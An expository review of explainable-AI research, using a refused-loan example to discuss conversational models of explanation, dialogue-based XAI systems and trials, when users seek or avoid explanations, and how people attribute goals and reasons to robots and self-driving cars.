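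A listener who expects speakers to select causes this way can also learn things the speaker hasn't said. Suppose the applicant knows that the refusal depended on all three features, and a loan officer tells her that the reason was her debt. She can infer that her debt is unusually high compared with other applicants. Now suppose her years of employment have the largest attribution, and the bank's software gives that as the reason instead. She may conclude that two years is unusually short, when it is within the ordinary range for the bank's applicants.

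## Is explaining a conversation, and does dialogue with an AI explain better?

The applicant can infer from "your debt" that her debt is unusually high only if she assumes that the loan officer chose this cause with her in mind. Such assumptions are central to Denis Hilton's theory of explanation. In a passage that Miller quotes, Hilton points out that the verb "to explain" takes three terms, as in "someone explains something to someone". A person can work out the cause of an event alone but needs a hearer to explain it to.

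*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) divides explanation into two stages. The explainer first looks for the account most likely to be true, then fits it to the question and the hearer, which Hilton calls "explanation-tuning". For example, cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket of the Challenger space shuttle, and one seal burned through. Someone who asks about the shuttle's design should hear about the seals, and someone who asks about the decision to launch should hear about the weather. Both answers come from the same account and are equally likely to be true.

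Hilton's experiments suggest that people judge truth and relevance separately. In one story, a watch breaks when a hammer hits it. Participants who learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test found "the hammer hit it" less informative and less relevant, but believed it just as firmly. In another story, a man blames his factory for his lung cancer. Participants who learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family began to doubt that his explanation was true.

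Feature attribution covers only the first stage. The bank's list of attributions is the same whether the applicant, a loan officer or an auditor reads it.

### Grice's maxims and the refused loan

For the second stage, Hilton turned to the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described conversation as a cooperative effort governed by four groups of rules, or maxims. Suppose the loan officer tells the applicant, "You owe 20,000 euros. If you owed 12,000 or less, we would have granted the loan." Each maxim applies to this answer:

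- **Quality:** Say only what you believe and have evidence for. The formula confirms both sentences. It would not support a further claim that her debt makes her likely to default.
- **Quantity:** Give as much information as the hearer needs, and no more. She knows what she owes but not what the bank would accept, so "your debt" alone would tell her too little. The whole formula would probably be too much.
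- **Relation:** Be relevant. The answer helps if she wants to know how to get the loan. It doesn't help if she wants to know what has changed since last year, because her debt is the same.
- **Manner:** Be clear, brief and orderly. "Debt contributed −0.5 relative to the baseline" is also true, but few applicants would understand it.

The maxims can conflict. Hilton notes that a vague explanation such as "something about the booster rocket" is likely to be true but useless, while a more precise one is more likely to be false.

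Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to mention, which Grice called implicature. The applicant may conclude that only a smaller debt would have got her the loan, although an income of 40,000 euros would also have been enough. An explanation can therefore mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

Irrelevant details can mislead in the same way. Miller describes experiments in which Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read irrelevant facts about the student, and their predictions were less extreme in both cases. Tetlock and Boettger argued that these participants assumed the extra facts mattered. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been chosen at random. If a bank shows an applicant every item in her file, she may likewise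 give less weight to the items that decided her case, unless she knows that the software displays everything automatically.

### Fitting the answer to what the hearer knows

Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should leave out what the hearer already knows. *Attribution in conversational context* (Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people do this. By Miller's account, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a fight at school. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then had to explain to another person, who was really a researcher, why George had attacked someone. Participants were told that this person knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither.

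In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants tended to name the cause they thought the other person didn't know. In a second experiment, they changed their explanation of the same event when they addressed someone with different knowledge. People who habitually adjust their behaviour to their company tailored their explanations no more than others did, and if anything less, although the researchers had reason to expect them to do it most.

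People also tailor their explanations to a questioner's apparent interests. College students did so in *Telling what they want to know* when they explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist.

In the loan example, the officer should tell the applicant the debt limit, but should tell a colleague who knows the formula but not her file that she owes 20,000 euros. The decision and its cause are the same in both cases. Participants in the George experiment had an easier task than the bank's software would have, because they were told what the hearer knew.

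### What a system needs for a conversation

The idea of explaining through dialogue is older than current XAI methods. Gilbert's *Explanation and dialogue* reviewed explanation in expert systems, programs that give advice based on rules and facts. The first expert systems showed users an edited record of the program's reasoning, which helped developers find faults but was of little use to most users. Researchers then turned to dialogues in which the user and the system could negotiate what to explain.

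Miller describes two such projects from the early 1990s. Alison Cawsey's EDGE planned what to say separately from how to organise the conversation. It kept track of the topic, its progress towards the goal of the explanation, and its assumptions about what the user knew. If a user interrupted, EDGE opened a smaller dialogue within the main one. Its evaluation was informal and involved only a few people. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris built a system that also represented the effect each statement was meant to have on the user, so that it could try again after a misunderstanding. Conversation analysts call this correction "repair".

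In the loan example, the software would need at least a record of what it has already told the applicant. Without one, it might answer "I still don't understand" by repeating itself. It would also need an estimate of what she knows, which it could update from her questions. If she asks what "baseline" means, for example, it should stop using the word.

The software must also be able to defend its answers. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar found that most statements in explanations back up a claim rather than report a cause. If the applicant replies that she owes only 10,000 euros, the bank has to show where its figure comes from before the rest of its explanation is useful.

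It is also hard to know when an explanation has succeeded. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that the explainer should examine the explainee, because people can believe they understand something when they don't. To pass, the explainee must answer a new question rather than repeat what she has heard. The bank could ask the applicant what would happen if she owed 15,000 euros. Her score would be −0.15, so she should answer that the bank would still refuse. Walton also included a rule for ending the dialogue for practical reasons, since some explainees might otherwise ask for explanations forever.

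### A protocol derived from recorded explanations

Walton's models describe how an explanation ought to proceed. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues instead derived a protocol from transcripts of 398 explanation dialogues. The transcripts came from interviews by journalists, hearings at a supreme court, question sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. The researchers labelled the parts of each dialogue by hand, for example as a "why" question or a counterargument, and based the protocol on the patterns they found.

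In this protocol, a dialogue can begin with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer responds to a question with an explanation or asks for clarification. The explainee can then accept the explanation, dispute it or ask a follow-up question. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, where each side can concede, object or explain further. The conversation may then return to the original explanation. Arguments were common in most of the conversations between people but rare in those with chatbots.

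Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 players of *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. A program predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and eye movements, and the player could discuss these predictions in a chat window. In one exchange, the program's side predicted a route to Houston, the player objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso, and the program's side agreed.

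Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five broke its rules because people combined moves that it treats as separate, for example by disputing an explanation straight after asking a follow-up question. However, a hidden researcher wrote the program's messages, following the protocol. The result shows that players' replies mostly fitted the protocol, but not that software could hold such a conversation. Madumal and colleagues also didn't measure whether the dialogues helped players understand the predictions.

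### Explanations that both sides build

In the protocol, the explainer supplies the explanation and the explainee reacts to it, but on another view the two build it together. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) argues that the explanation in a conversation is the whole sequence of turns that produced and refined it, rather than any single message.

The loan applicant, for example, asks why the bank refused her, and the officer names her debt. She objects that she owed just as much last year, when the bank approved her. The officer now knows which comparison she has in mind, and tells her that her income has fallen by 20,000 euros. Neither could have produced this explanation alone, because she didn't know how the bank used her income and he didn't know her foil. Dialogue also gets around the problem of guessing an unstated foil, because the listener can correct a wrong guess.

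In an example from Mathur and Desai, a student gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times. An AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time, but she keeps misreading which term to isolate first. A human tutor would notice the pattern and ask her what she thinks went wrong. Their paper is a call for research, and they did not test whether adaptive conversations improve understanding. They point out that most XAI studies show people one explanation and measure the response, which cannot show what a follow-up question would have added.

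### Language models that answer questions about another model

Language models have made such conversations much easier to build. An early system was TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues developed for people who struggle to choose an explanation method or interpret its results (*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, 2022). It has a chat interface, a component that interprets the user's questions and words the replies, and another that runs the calculations needed to answer them.

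In this design, the language model doesn't need information about how the other model works. Suppose the applicant asks what would happen if she paid off 5,000 euros of her debt. The system would change her debt from 2 to 1.5, run the bank's formula again and get −0.15. The language model then only has to report that the bank would still refuse. It can misinterpret the question or misstate the result, but anyone with access to the formula can check the number. A chatbot's explanation of its own recommendation can't be checked this way, and whether that explanation is faithful is a separate problem.

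In the evaluation by Slack and colleagues, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel rather than existing systems to understand a model that predicts disease, and 85% of machine learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures measure preference, and people can prefer a system that doesn't improve their decisions.

### A trial with loan decisions

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested how conversational explanations affect decisions. 306 people each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 features such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, before they could change their answers.

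One group saw only the recommendation. A second also had a dashboard with five explanation methods under separate tabs, including SHAP, the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and a tool for testing altered applications. A third group used the same methods through a chat with ready-made questions. A fourth had a version of this chat that drew attention to the features participants had relied on when they decided alone. The fifth could type any question to GPT-4, which chose among the methods and explained the results. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan.

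The table gives the averages. Its columns on switching and on keeping a correct answer cover only cases where the participant and the AI at first disagreed.

| Group | Correct final answers | Switched when the AI was right | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with set questions | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
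| Chat tied to own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

All four groups with explanations gave up correct answers significantly more often than the group without them. The GPT-4 group also did so significantly more often than the dashboard group, but not significantly more often than the two other chat groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. On average, participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have given them 70%. But a bank that employs loan officers to catch its model's mistakes should worry most about officers abandoning correct answers. The percentages of correct answers abandoned are imprecise because the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications.

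In their abstract, He and colleagues credit conversation with better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests found no significant advantage for it on either. On the one objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations. That measure is questionable, though, because it compared the features participants called most important to their own decisions with the SHAP ranking for the model. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

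The trial also mainly tested whether a chat works better than a set of tabs, rather than whether dialogue works better than a single fixed explanation. Both Miller and Madumal et al. count a visual interface as dialogue if users can ask questions through it, and by that standard the dashboard already counted as dialogue.

### Does fluent conversation persuade without informing?

He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. Participants who felt they understood more, trusted the system more or found the explanations more useful also tended to over-rely on it. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since a general inclination to trust technology could produce the same pattern. Over-reliance may also occur because explanations of a wrong recommendation still list the features that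 support it, so a participant who asks more questions may collect more reasons to accept a mistake.

Mathur and Desai describe how conversation could add to the problem. In their example, a travel assistant recommends a destination to a man called David and, when he asks why, cites his earlier remarks about his child and his love of the outdoors. The answer is relevant and fits what he has said, as Hilton's model requires. But David can't tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or the assistant came up with the reason afterwards. Listeners normally assume that a speaker who follows Grice's maxims also believes what he says and has evidence for it. A language model can give relevant, brief and clear answers without meeting that condition.

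The case for dialogue is that it can do things a fixed explanation can't, such as let the applicant name her foil, question a figure or ask about a change she could actually make. The results of He and colleagues don't refute this, but they mean designers can't take a smooth conversation as a sign of understanding. Walton's examination would check understanding more directly. Before the software tells a loan officer what the model would decide about an altered application, it could ask the officer to predict the decision. A wrong prediction would reveal a misunderstanding the officer might never have thought to ask about.

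## Why do people seek explanations, and when do users want one from an AI?

A conversation about a decision starts only if someone wants to know more. An applicant the bank refused probably has questions, but one it approved may never wonder how it scored him. Psychologists have studied what makes people ask for explanations in everyday life. Research on AI users mostly records what they say they want, and much less of it examines whether they open an explanation when they can ignore it.

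### What explanations are for

The psychologist Fritz Heider thought people look for explanations to form a stable model of a person or thing, which they can use for prediction and control. If the applicant learns how much her debt lowers her score, she can predict the bank's answer to her next application and perhaps change it.

Miller credits Bertram Malle with perhaps the most complete account of everyday explanation. Malle says people ask for explanations for two reasons. The first is to find meaning, which involves reconciling contradictions in what they know. For example, a loan applicant who has always repaid her debts may want to know how the bank could have judged her a bad risk. The second is to manage social interaction, by creating a shared understanding or by changing what others believe, feel or do.

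Explanations can influence people, so the explainer and the recipient may have different goals. Miller suggests that if designers want users to act in some positive way, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause. But a user who believes a false explanation will be worse at predicting what the system does next, which would defeat the purpose Heider described.

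Tania Lombrozo argues that the main function of explanation is learning. People learn from producing explanations as well as from receiving them. Trying to explain why a claim is true or false changes how likely a person thinks it is, and Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo argue that even a failed attempt can improve understanding. A user who receives a finished explanation from an AI system may therefore miss the learning that comes from trying to produce one.

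### Surprise and curiosity

People tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. This makes sense if they want a model that predicts well, because a surprising event is evidence that their current model is wrong or incomplete. Surprise is also the first step in what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact, realises that it would be "a matter of course" if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

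People can also want explanations for things that did not surprise them. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people typically ask about plain facts out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens.

George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises when a person notices a gap between what she knows and what she wants to know. According to *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, experiments by Emily Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that people also become curious when they expect to learn something by looking further. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of apps that suggest diagnoses, summarises research in which expected learning and future usefulness strongly predicted "explanation-seeking curiosity", while lack of knowledge predicted it only moderately.

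This would explain why people can use a spam filter for years without knowing how it works or wanting to find out. It also means an applicant who expects not to understand the bank's explanation may not ask for one, even if she knows very little.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can't be curious about a gap in their understanding that they haven't noticed. The illusion of explanatory depth, which He and colleagues blamed for over-reliance on AI advice, can hide such gaps. The term comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, and *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation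 before rating themselves again.

Participants claimed to understand the items better before they tried to explain them than afterwards. They overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Other researchers have found this illusion of understanding in children and experts.

The cause may partly be that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. People who rate their understanding of a zipper may similarly be judging whether they can use one. Another possible cause is easy access to information. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*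 suggests that people may feel they "know" whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system.

A lack of questions is therefore weak evidence that users understand a system. A loan applicant who assumes that banks look mainly at income may accept a refusal without asking why, and never learn that she would have got the loan with less debt.

### What users say they want

The first evidence on users comes from systems whose mistakes have minor consequences. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, interviewed 21 people about everyday software that adapts to its users. Interviewees could often understand these systems without an explanation, and tended to think that viewing one would take more effort than it was worth. In a second study, 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

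Students were more interested in explanations from a tutoring program. Putnam and Conati (2019), in *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, recruited nine university students to use a program that teaches an algorithm. The program gives a hint when a student's behaviour resembles that of people who learned little. Each hint had an "explain hint" button, which asked the student what kind of explanation she would like instead of giving one.

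The eight students who received hints responded in this way to 51% of them. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), which describes the same pilot, counts 21 requests to know why the program gave a hint, 14 to know how it chose the hint, three for something else, and six responses declining an explanation. Students asked "why" mostly in the first half of the session and were more likely to decline an explanation later. They said they wanted explanations because they were curious or disagreed with the hint. Three of the eight said they had never needed an explanation.

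Putnam and Conati's percentage is hard to interpret. They had told students to look at the button at least once, which raises the number, but students may also have stopped using it when they saw that it explained nothing. Putnam and Conati also write that students wanted explanations for 54% of the hints, but students responded to a smaller share than that, and some of those responses declined an explanation.

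Users' expectations also influence whether they want an explanation. In *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021), a 181-participant study of a text classifier, Riveiro and Thill argued that systems may need to identify what users expect before explaining an output. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), they described situations involving such a classifier to participants and asked what explanation they would prefer. Some participants chose from a list, and others answered in their own words.

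When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. The rest mainly wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. When the output was unexpected, preferences varied more. Participants who chose from a list agreed less with one another, while those who wrote freely slightly favoured an explanation of how the system worked internally. This supports the link between surprise and wanting an explanation, but participants were responding to imagined situations and had nothing to gain or lose from the classifier's output.

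### Explanations or accuracy?

People value explanations more when a decision is important. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 participants. Representative samples of 258 people in the US and 246 in the UK rated how important it was for various AI systems to be understandable, even if they were accurate. The average rating was 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately important" and 5 "extremely important". In an earlier study in the series, the median rating was 5 for a system that reviews parole and 2 for one that organises pictures. Ratings were also higher for systems that allocate scarce resources.

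But participants preferred accuracy, on average, when they had to trade it off against explainability. Nussberger and colleagues showed 1,344 people in the US a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The preference for accuracy was slightly stronger when the stakes were high or resources were scarce.

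This is a severe test of the value of explanation, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive. Their results therefore show that most people would not accept a much worse system in return for explanations, but provide little evidence about smaller losses of accuracy, such as one or two percentage points.

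*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, which gave people more time to consider the question. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. Jurors compared three systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in two other settings they valued explainability at least as much. One reason they gave was that explanations help people learn and improve their future prospects, which also applies to someone who wants to reapply for a loan.

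### What users do when an explanation is optional

*Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) describes a difficulty inherent in asking people whether they want explanations. People tend to accept a particular explanation when researchers offer it, because accepting seems to have no downside. If researchers ask an open question instead, people have to imagine what they might have wanted, and may get it wrong.

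Observing behaviour avoids this problem, but few studies observe users who are free to ignore the explanation. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) provides some of the clearest figures, from a later version of the tutoring program that could explain its hints across six pages. Of 16 students who had to click a button to see an explanation, seven did so at least once, and only three of those seven went beyond the first page.

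Another 20 students saw the first page automatically with each hint, and the program asked them to reconsider if they tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds. Fourteen of them opened further pages. Eye tracking showed that these students looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for those who had to click. But they lost interest in the first page as it reappeared, typically looking at it for 5 to 40 seconds the first few times and 5 seconds or less later on.

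Bahel and colleagues deliberately recruited students with low scores for conscientiousness and for "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy thinking hard. Other students might open explanations more often, so 7 of 16 is not an estimate for users in general.

People may hardly read an explanation even when it is on the screen. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's suggestion and made a final decision. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or one given as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

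In one round of their study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in an explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers had expected people to read every explanation carefully, but they concluded that participants were still taking the task seriously, since quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so they had little reason to read on.

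Participants took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This fits the idea that surprise makes people look for explanations, but the evidence is indirect. The effect of agreement did not differ significantly between groups, including the one that saw no explanation. Part of the time saved must therefore have a cause other than reading less, probably that confirming an answer is quicker than reconsidering it.

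Data from everyday internet use suggest that people also rarely check AI output by opening the sources it cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined visits to search pages with an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the results. Only 1% of these visits led to a click on a source cited in the summary. Cited sources are only a parallel to explanations, since they don't explain why the AI wrote what it did, but both are optional and take effort to use.

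Click counts don't show why someone clicked. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), participants used a tool for finding unfairness in AI systems, with explanations that appeared when they hovered over or clicked on parts of the screen. How often they opened these explanations was unrelated to how well they understood the tool. Some were exploring out of curiosity, while others were confused and looking for help.

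### Wanting, using and benefiting

People generally say they want explanations more than they use them. They rate explanations as important in surveys, but fewer than half of the students in Bahel and colleagues' study opened one when they had to click for it. The studies differ too much in their tasks and participants to show how large the gap is. The survey answers may still be sincere, since a person can want explanations to be available in case something goes wrong without wanting to read one today.

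The people who open explanations are not always the ones who benefit. In the full experiment described in *Toward Personalized XAI*, 30 students were told they could open explanations of their hints if they wanted to. According to Bahel and colleagues, students with a low need for cognition engaged less with the explanations. Students low in conscientiousness learned more when explanations were available than when they were not, while highly conscientious students learned less.

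In Bahel and colleagues' experiment, students who were automatically shown the first page learned more than those who had to click to see it. Two of the students who had to click spent exceptionally long on the later pages but learned very little. They may have read so much because they were struggling. In Winikoff's experiment with a robot and a drone, people who received no explanation trusted the systems about as much as those who received one. A designer who wants to know whether explanations help therefore has to measure the benefit separately from requests and clicks.

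### Why people may avoid explanations

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, argue that XAI researchers wrongly assume users will engage with any explanation they receive. Their workshop position paper presents no data. They take their framework from Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, who proposed that people decide whether to seek information by estimating its practical, emotional and cognitive value. Each estimate can be positive, negative or zero, so people may ignore information or actively avoid it. The table applies the framework to the loan applicant.

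| Value | What she asks herself | Why she might want an explanation | Why she might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | Will it help me act? | She plans to apply again | She thinks nothing she does will change the result |
| Emotional | How will it make me feel? | She hopes to hear that she only just missed the threshold | She is afraid to hear that her debt is too high |
| Cognitive | Will it improve my understanding? | The bank approved her last year with the same debt | She thinks she already knows how banks decide |

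People can misjudge all three values. Beretta and Rinzivillo imagine someone who keeps asking an AI system why it forecasts a bad outcome because he wrongly believes that understanding the forecast will let him prevent the outcome. Another user skips the "limitations" section of an AI-generated financial plan because reading it would make her anxious. A third has used an assistant for weeks and thinks he knows how it works, which is another case of the illusion of explanatory depth.

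They consider the problem especially serious for AI agents that carry out many steps on their own. An explanation before the agent acts may overload the user, one during the task may distract her, and one afterwards comes too late to prevent harm.

Some results fit this argument. The people Bunt and colleagues interviewed weighed the effort of viewing an explanation against its likely benefit, and most of Riveiro and Thill's participants wanted no explanation of an output they had expected. But neither study tested whether users avoid explanations for emotional reasons. The framework could also fit almost any result, since it allows for both too much and too little interest in explanations. To test it, researchers would have to measure how people rate the three values, then see whether those ratings predict which explanations they open.

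### Reasons for people who don't ask

When people have a right to an explanation, whether they want one is the wrong standard for deciding whether to provide it. The European right to information about automated decisions does not depend on a person's curiosity. A loan applicant may not ask because she trusts the bank, fears the answer or doesn't know that a model made the decision, and none of these reasons makes the decision more likely to be correct.

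Explanations can also protect people who don't read them. Nussberger and colleagues describe how a hospital's allocation of Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Once this was known, the officials could no longer use the algorithm as an excuse, which mattered to every worker the formula had passed over, including those who had never asked about it.

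A low click rate is therefore a good reason to leave explanations out of a music app, but not out of a system that decides on loans. It may still affect how the bank presents explanations. The bank could state the main reason in the refusal letter and keep the details available for when the applicant disputes a figure or applies again. Participants in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* likewise valued being able to return to explanations while using the tool, instead of seeing them only at the start.

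## Do people explain AI agents by their beliefs, goals and reasons?

The applicant might tell a friend that the bank's computer "thought" she was a bad risk, although the software only added three weighted numbers and subtracted 1. People describe far simpler things this way. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and viewers described the movements as actions with human-like intentions.

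Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and traits. If people apply it to moving shapes, they may also apply it to robots and software. They may then expect explanations from these systems to use the same terms, which a list of feature attributions does not contain.

### Malle's theory of everyday explanation

In Bertram Malle's theory, people explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently, so they first have to decide which kind they are explaining. In the 1990s, Malle and Joshua Knobe studied how people decide this by asking them to rate written descriptions of behaviour and to define words such as "intentional". *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) summarises the five things people look for: a desire, a belief, an intention, skill and awareness.

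Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It usually takes the main corridor, but today it takes a longer route through the basement. A nurse who sees this will regard the detour as intentional if she thinks that the robot:

- wanted the medicine to reach the ward (desire)
- believed that the basement route led there (belief)
- meant to go that way (intention)
- was able to do so reliably and not just by luck (skill)
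- knew what it was doing at the time (awareness)

If a robot ends up in the basement because a lift went to the wrong floor, its arrival there was unintentional, so people will just cite the lift as the cause. They have three other kinds of explanation for intentional behaviour.

| Kind of explanation | What it explains | What the nurse might say |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why the agent chose the action | "It wanted to deliver the medicine and thought the main corridor was closed." |
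| Causal history of reasons | Where the agent's reasons came from | "The engineers programmed it to trust the closure notices." |
| Enabling factor | How the action succeeded | "The basement doors open for it automatically." |
| Cause | Unintentional behaviour | "The lift went to the wrong floor." |

A reason explanation describes the situation as the agent saw it, so it can be correct even if the agent was wrong. If the notice was out of date and the main corridor was open, the robot still took the basement because it "thought" the corridor was closed. A causal history explanation covers influences that the agent did not consider when it chose, and may not have known about. These can include traits, as in "it's a cautious robot".

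People can also state a reason with or without words for mental states, as Thellman and de Graaf point out in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. "Because the main corridor was closed" gives the same reason as "because it thought the main corridor was closed", but the second version leaves open whether the corridor was closed.

Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni propose that people judge explanations of behaviour by how simple they are and how well they make the action look rational. If a robot takes a detour to deliver medicine to a ward, its goal of delivering the medicine doesn't explain the detour by itself, because the main corridor leads to the ward too. The robot's belief that the main corridor was closed makes the detour rational.

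### Should autonomous systems explain themselves this way?

Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that people should explain AI agents by the agents' beliefs, goals and reasons. According to Miller, their argument is that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations of those agents to use the same concepts as explanations of people. Thellman and de Graaf add that a decision tree may suit the engineers who have to check a robot, but other people need explanations in ordinary language about beliefs and desires.

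To meet this expectation, a robot would have to distinguish its intentional actions from accidents, then give reasons for the actions and causes for the accidents. The hospital robot should not give a reason for being in the basement if a faulty lift took it there.

The argument moves from how people explain behaviour to how machines should explain theirs. Experiments can test whether people explain what machines do by beliefs, goals and reasons, and whether they like such explanations. But even if both are true, an explanation of this kind may be inaccurate if nothing in the machine corresponds to the belief or goal it cites.

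### Experiments with robots and self-driving cars

Thellman and colleagues describe two lines of research that lead to different expectations. The film of moving shapes suggests that people will treat almost anything as an agent, whatever it looks like. But in a brain-imaging study, people responded less strongly to a monkey's mouth movements than to a human's, and least strongly to a dog's. People might therefore understand a human-like robot more easily than a self-driving car.

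To compare a robot with a human, Thellman and colleagues showed 90 university students pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Captions described eight behaviours, such as mopping the floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked dinner. The students rated how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible seven kinds of cause were as explanations for it, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

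The average rating for intention was almost the same for the person (4.14) and the robot (4.16). Only 12 of the plausibility ratings differed significantly between the two. Thellman and colleagues write that the ratings were similar in 46 of 58 cases, but seven causes multiplied by eight behaviours makes 56 cases, so the correct number is probably 44.

Nine of the 12 differences concerned goals or lasting traits. In all eight situations, students on average found traits a less plausible explanation for the robot's behaviour than for the person's, though the difference was not always significant. They were also more inclined to see a purpose in some of the robot's mishaps than in the person's. When Ellis broke a glass, the average rating for "a conscious goal" was 2.5 for the robot and 1.6 for the person.

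The captions may have made the robot seem more human, since lying requires intent. The students also rated causes that the researchers had supplied, so the study shows which explanations people accept, but not which ones they come up with. Thellman and de Graaf cite another study, *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019), as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans.

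Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, collected explanations in people's own words. Their 54 participants watched short animations of traffic from above, each showing a blue car in one of 14 situations. In one, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians. Half of the participants read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. Everyone responded to four prompts:

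- Describe what the car did.
- Explain why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal.
- Explain how the situation influenced it.
- Describe changes to the situation that would make it act differently.

Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38% of the responses referred to the car's goals or intentions. The figure is approximate because it comes from a search for phrases such as "in order to" and "need to", which don't always express a goal. The researchers had also told participants where the car was going, which may have encouraged them to mention goals.

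Another 382 people rated the responses to the other three prompts. Gyevnar and colleagues combined ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed each response was into a measure of quality. Responses about reaching a goal and responses about influences scored about equally well, and both scored slightly higher than responses about changes to the situation. But the prompt about changes didn't ask for an explanation, so some responses to it were bound to be poor explanations. One response, that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians, scored 2.13 out of 5.

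Across all three prompts, people rated responses higher on quality and trust when they thought the responses mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. These perceived mentions predicted the ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured. However, the same people rated the responses and judged whether they mentioned goals, so they may have seen more purpose in a response because they liked it.

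Participants' explanations of self-driving cars and ordinary cars didn't differ significantly in quality or in how much they seemed to mention goals. But the rating questions called the car self-driving in every case, so the experiment doesn't show whether people expect different explanations from a machine than from a human driver.

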